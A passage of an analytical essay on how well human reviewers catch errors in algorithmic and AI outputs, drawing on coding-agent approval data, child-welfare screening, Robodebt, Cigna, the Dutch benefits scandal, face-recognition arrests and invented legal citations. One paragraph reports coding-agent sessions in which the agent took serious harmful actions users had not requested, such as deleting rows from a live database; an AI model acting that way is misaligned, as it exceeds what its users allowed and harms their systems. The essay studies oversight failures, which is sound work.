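Workplace records, unlike the experiments, cover months or years of decisions with real consequences. But they usually show only what the reviewer did with an output, not whether the output was wrong.

### Commands and plans

Coding agents produce unusually large records of human review because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put approvals at 93%. The difference may be because users became less careful, the agent got better at proposing commands, or the company counted differently.

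Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans but click through commands, which is plausible. A plan is usually in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants done, which she knows better than the agent does. A command is a line of code that interrupts her in the middle of a job, and she may see hundreds of them in a day. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

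But a plan contains more steps than a command, and that alone could produce the difference. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they arrive as separate commands or as items in a plan, and rejects any plan containing a step she objects to. If her objections are independent, she will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of sixteen-step plans, even though she reads them no more carefully than commands. An organisation that replaced many small approvals with a few large ones could therefore see its approval rate fall without any improvement in the review.

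Users may reject a command for reasons other than spotting a danger, such as when a harmless command isn't what they wanted. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users stop 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Out of 100,000 commands, they would stop about 14 dangerous ones. If they rejected 3% of all commands, or 3,000, more than 99% of the rejections would be for some other reason.

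The 97% also leaves out commands that users have stopped reviewing, so the share of all commands that run without an objection must be higher. By June 2026, about 48% of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules broad enough to let practically any command run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

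Anthropic also examined some of the harm that got through, using a model to grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Where users approved commands by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Where an automated check approved the commands, 2.4% did. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, people evidently do approve harmful commands on real systems.

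### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The best field evidence that professionals can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will end up in foster care or that somebody will report the family again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

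The fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the model should have produced. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart.

Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the label on the rest, even though each override needed a supervisor's consent.

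They did better when the fault made a score too low:

| Calls shown with a score of 11 to 15 | Screener chose to investigate | Investigated families that then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Score was too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Score was correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, screeners showed a similar ability to discriminate only in the top range.

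The screeners could have done this without noticing that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the same records the tool was supposed to use. If they judged a case mainly from the call and the records, their decisions would follow the correct score more closely than the faulty one, because the correct score also came from the records. They didn't ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated more high-scoring calls and fewer low-scoring ones after it was introduced. But the result may be better evidence that reviewers should have their own information than that they are good at checking a machine's output.

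"Wrong" here also means only that a score differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The fault was easy to catch in one respect, because a screener with the family's file open can see history that the tool has missed. She has no such advantage when the model gives too much weight to something in the file.

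De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators in 1983. The study ends in December 2017, only sixteen months after the tool arrived, so it can't show how well later hires would do.

### The racial gap in the same county

Cheng and colleagues used later data from Allegheny County to ask whether screeners corrected racial disparities in the tool's scores, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The county then told them that their dataset contained errors and sent a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

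| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the tool's disparity by almost 11 points. That is correct relative to what would have happened if the county had followed every high score. But the gap hardly changed from what it was before the county adopted the tool, so the screeners kept the tool from widening the existing disparity but did little to reduce it.

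The hypothetical comparison is also somewhat biased against the tool, because following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the screeners investigated about 47%. Investigating only the children with a mandatory label, about 27% of the total, would have narrowed the gap to 11.7 points. At the screeners' rate of 47%, the gap would probably have been between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above 7.1.

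Their finding on accuracy did not hold in the new data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners who used it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. The two datasets differed mainly in which calls were excluded and how each child was identified. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Any single figure for the accuracy of a public agency's reviewers probably calls for the same caution.

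### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Other agencies report almost no overrides. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview and 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Job centres offered little to people in the third profile, about 30% of the unemployed. Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. The main reason was that they had no time to consider the result, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

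Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the woman's police protection. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the level the system assigned in 95% of cases.

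Eticas, a Spanish non-profit, took the 95% figure from a 2014 publication rather than measuring it. The interior ministry never gave the auditors its data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces the figure to 2014. The police changed the form in 2019, and Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) has since introduced a new protocol, so the figure can't be relied on to describe current practice. Eticas also restates it at one point as 95% of officers, which is a different claim because the other 5% of officers might have changed many scores.

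The Polish figure has a similar problem, because AlgorithmWatch does not say that the country's Supreme Audit Office checked how often clerks overrode the profiling. The office did find the profiling ineffective and liable to discriminate.

Suppose both figures are right. They still set only an upper limit on how many errors the reviewers caught, because a reviewer can't have stopped more wrong outputs than she overrode:

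catch rate ≤ share of outputs overridden / share of outputs that are wrong.

Polish job centre clerks accepted 99% of the profiling system's results. If one profile in ten was wrong, they caught less than 10% of the errors, but if only one in 200 was wrong, they could have caught all of them. A low override rate is therefore alarming only when there is separate evidence that the machine is often wrong. There was some in Poland, where 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Given those views, it is very unlikely that the clerks accepted the results because they trusted them.

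The Spanish case is harder to judge. Eticas reports that officers may only raise the level of risk, so they can't record that a score is too high. In a study by López-Ossorio and colleagues (2016), the system found no appreciable risk in 211 of 407 cases, and the woman reported new violence within three months in only three of those. On that measure, an officer who left nearly all such scores unchanged was usually right. But women don't report every attack, and a three-month follow-up misses later ones. A missed case can also be fatal. Police in Madrid accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The article also says that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

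The records may miss some overrides. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish clerks in some places adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who knows the scoring can do this by picking a different answer from the list, and the log will then show that she accepted the computer's result. In a Spanish case described by del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low, but officers recorded the lower rating of "no appreciable risk" without making further enquiries. Either the ban on lowering scores came later, or the officers found a way round it. In 2020 a court held the interior ministry liable for the poor protection she received.

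Poland's 1% override rate is not directly comparable with the 34% of mandatory labels that Allegheny's screeners overrode. The Polish figure covers every output, while the American one covers only the most extreme scores, which called for an expensive response, so the gap does not show that the Americans were better reviewers. The difference in working conditions probably matters more. Allegheny's screeners had their own evidence from the call, and they overrode labels despite needing a supervisor's approval. The Polish clerks had little time and were afraid of their supervisors.

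### Judges who had other aims

Reviewers can also override scores often, and more for some groups than for others. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. The scores influenced the judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because the judges were systematically lenient towards young people, whose scores were high because the young reoffend more often.

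This leniency is under-reliance if judged only by the risk of reoffending, which the score predicts. The judges could reply that they were deciding something else. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable, and a model that predicts reoffending doesn't measure culpability. The table of right and wrong outputs works only if the reviewer and the machine have the same task. An organisation that wants to measure its reviewers must first determine whether they do, and this can't be determined from the Virginia records.

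Uneven use of a tool is harder to defend when it follows race. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners were less willing to follow the tool for one race than for the other, or for richer neighbourhoods than for poorer ones.

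### Colonoscopists without their AI

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise a machine lose the skill to do its job. Records from four Polish endoscopy centres provide one of the few workplace tests of this prediction. Doctors there began using an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, but still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

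| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about six fewer patients in every 100 examined.

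The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. In many trials, this kind of AI has helped doctors find more adenomas, so if nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have risen above 28.4%, but it was lower. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else may have changed that affected both groups. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

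Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched the picture less thoroughly without it, which would resemble the carry-over in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to distinguish between the two.

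### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover workplaces that keep no useful logs. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

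These figures are shares of people, not of outputs, so someone who once pasted an unchecked summary into an email counts the same as someone who never checks anything. If 66% of employees skipped the check on one output in 50 and the rest always checked, the survey would report 66%, although only about 1.3% of outputs went unchecked.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for work at least weekly for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Respondents described 936 occasions when they had used it for work, and said they had thought critically on 555 of them (59%). They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. The direction of cause is unclear, because trust may lead people to check less, but people may also trust the AI more on routine tasks that need little thought.

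A smaller study examined CoSLR, software that drafts systematic reviews of research and stops at several checkpoints until the researcher confirms the result. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people try it for about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 30% rated it at 1 or 2. About 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand. Those who trusted unchecked output more tended to expect the software to save them more time, although the link was modest.

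Islam and colleagues describe this as an attitude, not as evidence that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have understood "additional" to mean checking beyond what the software already required. The researchers also did not measure the summaries' accuracy, so there is no way to tell whether a rating of 4 was too high. Their most useful observation is that a single click satisfies each checkpoint, so the software's log would look the same whether a researcher had read every source or none.

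Asking people about their trust and reliance is a poor substitute for watching what they do, as the experiments with the analysts and the European professionals showed. Even people who answer honestly don't always know what influenced them.

The same doubt applies to doctors who say they ignore a machine. For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 Stockholm physicians who regularly read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. A computer already printed its own interpretation of each trace. The physicians worried about over-reliance, particularly among inexperienced colleagues. One said he did not use the computer's interpretation, but it appeared in front of him whenever he read a trace. He may well have ignored it, but wrong suggestions misled even the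 very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

People are more reliable about why they do things at work, at least when they are aware of their reasons. A log would show that Polish clerks accepted 99% of profiles, but not that they were short of time and afraid of their supervisors. Finding that out required asking them, and the two problems need different solutions.

### When only some of the answers come in

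Even an organisation that follows up its decisions usually learns the right answer for only some of them. An investigator visits a family only if a screener refers the case, and a lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool flags 200 calls to a child-protection hotline as high risk. The screeners investigate 150 of them and find a child in danger in 60 cases. They override the flag on the other 50, and nobody visits those families. The records contain 60 right flags and 90 wrong ones that the screeners approved, but a researcher cannot tell from them which of the 50 overridden flags were right.

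| The 50 overridden flags | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 36% | 0% |
| Half wrong | 22% | 29% |
| All right | 0% | 45% |

The screeners may be good at choosing which flags to override, or their overrides may do more harm than good, and more records of the same kind would not show which. If the agency assumes that the overridden families resemble the investigated ones, it would conclude that 20 of the 50 flags were right. But the screeners presumably chose those families because they looked safer, so the agency would be assuming that the screeners have no skill.

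The decision can also change the outcome. If police protect a woman because her score is high and nobody attacks her, the score looks like a false alarm, even though acting on it may have saved her life. In Allegheny County, one measure of the tool's accuracy was whether a child later went into foster care, which is far more likely after an investigation than without one.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided both problems by measuring outcomes that did not depend on the agency's own decisions. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20. The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated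 their families.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the group without them, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both. This is strong evidence that the tool helped the teams. It is less certain that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because the law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide by itself. Their simulations suggest that the teams did better, but the researchers had to assume what would have happened to children whom nobody visited.

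The teams got this result even though they investigated children with high scores no more often than before. Grimon and Mills infer from notes written during the teams' discussions that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history and left more time to consider what had recently changed. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases. An agency that judged the tool by how often its staff agreed with the scores would probably have concluded that they were ignoring it.

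## Inquiries into decisions that reviewers failed to stop

An agency's records often don't show what the correct decision was, but outsiders can sometimes establish it later. An official inquiry can demand documents and question the people involved, and a reporter can find a man police arrested for someone else's crime. Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt welfare scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Such investigations can also reveal what reviewers could see and what their managers wanted from them, which logs rarely record.

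Five well-documented cases contain three kinds of failure: no review at all, review in name only, and real review of the wrong thing.

| Case | What the machine produced | Who checked it | Who exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Welfare debts calculated from tax records | Nobody | Recipients, tribunals and a royal commission |
| Cigna, United States | Refusals to pay for medical tests | Company doctors | Reporters with internal documents |
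| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Risk scores that picked claims for checking | Benefit officials | Parents, regulators and parliament |
| Face recognition, United States | People who resembled a suspect | Police officers | The people arrested, and reporters |
| Reports and court filings | Citations and summaries | Consultants and lawyers | Outside readers, opposing lawyers and judges |

### Debts that nobody checked

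Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing those reports with tax records, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to Information Age, the department averaged each person's yearly income from tax office records. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department claimed to have overpaid them, in some cases as far back as 2010.

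Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and earns A$26,000 in the second half. She correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and concealed A$13,000 in total.

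An official with the recipient's payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes, but Robodebt had removed human checking. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the automation as "extremely rigid", with no way to depart from set actions. The recipient had to find the error herself, perhaps using payslips from five years earlier.

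The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials checking one debt at a time could have corrected the inaccuracy, but they could not have made the method lawful. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that another department had raised the need for new legislation in early 2015, and that the commission found that the proposal later sent to the cabinet was misleading.

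Many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a ruling on one person's debt left the method in place for everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts based only on averaging for almost three more years.

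The tribunals had authority only over individual cases, and nobody with authority over the scheme acted on their findings. An organisation with its own reviewers could fail in the same way if it corrects each file they send back but never investigates why so many are wrong.

### Doctors who signed in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna used software to check claims against a list, called PXDX, of the tests it would pay for with each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal and a company doctor signed the refusal, usually along with many others, without opening the patient's file.

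Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

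These doctors had the training to judge a claim and the formal authority to reject the software's answer, but without enough time or the patient's records they couldn't meaningfully review it. Fatigue and misplaced trust can't explain much of this failure, because even an alert and sceptical doctor would have had almost nothing to examine. A warning that the list could be wrong wouldn't have helped.

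Cigna's financial incentives explain more. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that for cheaper claims, a full review cost more than paying the bill. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If it wrongly refuses a $300 bill and every patient who appeals wins, it pays an average of $15 of the $300 it owes. Spending $200 worth of a doctor's time to prevent that mistake would save the patient an average of $285 but leave Cigna worse off.

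Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care because the reviews happen after treatment. It also called the claim that doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to give details. ProPublica's account is based on internal spreadsheets and several former employees, which are fairly strong evidence of how the doctors worked but much weaker evidence of how many refusals were wrong, since refusals based on a list of accepted tests may often be right.

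Appeals can't settle that question. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna in which a member of Congress pointed out that about 80% of appealed refusals of prior authorization, a different kind of refusal, are overturned. If patients appealed 15,000 of 300,000 PXDX refusals and won at the same rate, 12,000 would be overturned. Nobody would have examined the other 285,000, so the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 4% to 99%.

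One patient, Nick van Terheyden, did appeal. He is a doctor, and the $350 blood test that Cigna refused to cover had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor apparently read his records but still asked the wrong question, upholding the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

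Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports their argument that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. These are allegations, not court findings. The complaint gives the same 1.2-second average that ProPublica published, so it shouldn't count as a second source for that figure.

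### Officials who applied the rules

Dutch benefit officials opened the files, so their failure is harder to explain than Cigna's. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a model every month on new and changed claims for rent and childcare benefit. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, told parliament that the model gave each claim a risk score from 0 to 1. The authority then sent officials as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to handle.

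The officials did not know a claim's score or why the model had picked it. They checked whether the claim met the legal requirements and asked the claimant for documents if something looked wrong. In a later letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) stressed that staff always made the final decision, and reported that they handled the claims of about 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019.

Britain's DWP hides its model's score from officials in much the same way, which should protect them from automation bias because they have no score to defer to. Yet Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) recounts how the Dutch authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

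Much of the harm came from the standard that officials applied. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of her share of the fees, an official could stop her childcare benefit and reclaim what the state had already paid. A missing signature could be enough, according to Amnesty International, and the bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. An official who demanded the money because of a missing signature had checked the file correctly under the authority's reading of the law. Officials also made plain mistakes, such as losing documents that parents had sent and then cutting the benefit because the documents were missing.

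Parts of the process had no review. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, so they could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International also reports that the authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. This gave it a reason to keep the strict standard whether or not its accusations were right.

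The other problem was that the system selected some groups' claims disproportionately often. Not having Dutch nationality raised a claim's score, and single people and people on low incomes were also over-represented among those selected. Suppose 20% of all claims contain a small mistake, and officials check 5% of the claims from one group and 1% of those from another. Out of 10,000 claims from each group, they will penalise 100 people in the first and 20 in the second, even if they treat every file alike. As with the recruiter who reads twenty applications, no single file would show the disparity.

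In 2013, a deputy ombudsman questioned the use of nationality. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began an inquiry after a tip-off in April 2017. The tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks, and did not correct that statement until April 2019. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The ministry admits that the authority had evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in, but did not properly examine its output as a whole until late 2019.

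Amnesty International criticises the authority for using a "black box" that scored files for reasons officials couldn't see. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but showing officials the score might have made their decisions worse. An official who reads "high risk" next to a foreign name could treat a missing signature as proof of fraud. It would probably have been safer to keep the score from whoever judged the file, and to give someone else the totals by nationality and income, with the power to stop the model.

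The two accounts also differ on what happened to selected claimants. Amnesty International writes that the authority suspended their benefits. According to the ministry, people with an existing claim kept their old payment and waited only for the increase they had requested, while new claimants sometimes waited months for any money.

The model was only part of the scandal. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to it. The authority also separately investigated suspected organised fraud, and some of these investigations also used the scores. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the scandal could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

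### Matches that looked like the suspect

Face-recognition software compares a suspect's picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists people who look similar. An officer is then supposed to find out whether any of them committed the crime. In January 2025 the Washington Post described eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Seven of the eight were Black, according to Fortune (2025).

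Unlike Cigna's doctors, these officers could have gathered evidence the machine never had, such as an alibi, and had the authority to drop the suspect. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* reproduces the Post's list of failures. Police failed to collect key evidence in five of the eight cases. In three, they ignored the suspect's physical characteristics, including one woman's pregnancy, and in two, they ignored evidence that contradicted their theory.

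In six cases police relied on problematic witness statements. A witness who is asked to identify the person the software found may repeat the software's mistake instead of checking it independently, because the software picks people who resemble the culprit. Suppose that witnesses recognise the real culprit 80% of the time and wrongly pick an innocent stranger 5% of the time. Police who start out thinking a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty should be 94% sure once the witness picks him. But if witnesses wrongly pick an innocent person who resembles the culprit 40% of the time, the identification raises the chance of guilt only to 67%, and one in three people whom police arrest on this evidence would be innocent.

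This is a genuine review, but of the wrong thing, and it resembles the radiologists' mistake of counting the same shadow twice. An officer who compares the two photographs himself has the same problem. A phone record or bank transaction would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance.

Other departments seem to have skipped the review. Biometric Update reports that the Post found 23 departments with sufficiently detailed records, 15 of which had arrested people the software picked out without any independent evidence against them. For another 17 departments, the records did not show whether officers had looked for such evidence. A single arrest of this kind was enough for a department to be counted among the 15, so the figures don't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence.

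These figures also don't show how much the software changed police behaviour. The Post found that some officers seemed to "treat software suggestions as facts", which sounds like automation bias, but police also arrested the wrong people on thin evidence before they had the software. An officer who never checks alibis would make some of the same mistakes after a tip from a neighbour.

The arrests have continued. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen. In July 2025, federal marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. In August 2025, police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess.

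The real number is probably higher. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) points out that most departments don't have to disclose their use of face recognition, and Biometric Update reports that officers often worded their accounts to obscure it. Defendants who never learn that software identified them can't argue that the software was wrong.

### Citations that nobody looked up

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited academic work that does not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee (about US$290,000), Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

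Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the government that the errors got in when staff used generative AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The whole team had received training that covered the need to check AI output against its sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Six weeks later, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), signed by the chief executive, stated that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first letter describes a real review that missed things, while the second suggests that the firm skipped part of the review it should have done. Neither says how many errors staff corrected, so nobody outside Deloitte can calculate what share they caught.

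Staff may have seen the task as formatting and so looked for misplaced commas rather than nonexistent books. Two of the false citations offered a clue, because both were to books about the rule of law by the same scholar, from the same publisher and in the same year. Staff had also given the AI their complete source list. If that list was accurate, they could have found every work the AI added by comparing the list with the finished footnotes.

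According to SightsIn Plus, the errors came to light because Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, read the report. He knew the field well enough to notice that it credited his colleagues with books they had never written. A report on a less specialised subject, or one that the government had kept private, might never have had such a reader. In TechRadar, Hale (2026) described inventions similar to Deloitte's in a report on AI by KPMG, another consultancy.

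Lawyers have made the same mistake in court, where an opponent has every reason to look up their citations. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Checking a citation requires a source other than the machine that produced it, but when the judge asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that, more recently, lawyers for an American campaign group who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

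Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of such cases. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes mainly those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count has risen quickly:

- Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave 712 decisions in late December 2025.
- Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

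New cases may now be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the slowdown to better AI tools. But the 1,390 cases from 2026 and the 712 earlier decisions add up to 2,102, more than 200 short of his total, so he has probably added older cases since last December. Recent quarters may also grow as he adds cases, and part of the decline may only reflect the delay in logging them.

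The list doesn't measure how well lawyers check their work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may have no lawyer to check anything. She also describes errors that are harder to detect than a fake case, such as an argument that subtly hurts the client, which a lawyer can miss even after looking up every citation.

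### What a list of failures leaves out

All five cases became known because something went wrong. If a Deloitte employee deletes an invented book before the report goes out, no newspaper writes about it. Assuming that courts noticed every filing with fake citations, Charlotin's 2,334 cases would mean that people stopped about 77% of the bad drafts if there were 10,000 of them, and 99.8% if there were a million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", and nothing in the list contradicts him.

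The same selection effect explains why outsiders exposed these failures. If reviewers had found the problems early, there would have been no scandals to investigate.

Investigators also work with hindsight. Failing to check an alibi looks like an obvious mistake once everyone knows the suspect was innocent, but detectives may skip the same check in many cases where they have the right person. To show that skipping it causes wrongful arrests, a researcher would need to know how often police skip it when the suspect is guilty.

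Inquiries are therefore better at showing how a review can fail than how often it does, and even one case can be informative. The Dutch case shows that hiding a score from reviewers isn't enough to prevent unfair decisions, and the Cigna case shows that a qualified person's signature doesn't prove that anyone examined the claim.

Researchers don't have to wait for a scandal to count the invented references that reviewers missed, because a computer can check whether a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers and editors had caught only a fraction of such errors. The audit can't count invented references that authors removed before submission.

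## How far expert reviewers agree with one another

A computer can check whether a cited book exists, but it usually can't tell whether a diagnosis was right or a claimant was honest. An organisation that wants to measure its reviewers' accuracy usually has to compare their answers with another expert's, and that expert's mistakes distort the measurement.

Suppose a machine gets 30 outputs in 1,000 wrong, and a perfect reviewer stops all 30 and nothing else. An expert who is right 97% of the time then checks the same 1,000 outputs. She marks about 29 of the 30 wrong outputs as wrong, but she also marks about 29 of the 970 correct outputs as wrong. By her count, about 58 outputs were wrong and the reviewer stopped half of them, so the perfect reviewer appears to have a catch rate of about 50%.

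Organisations rarely know how often their experts are right, but they can find out how often two experts agree by giving both the same cases. When two experts disagree about a case with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

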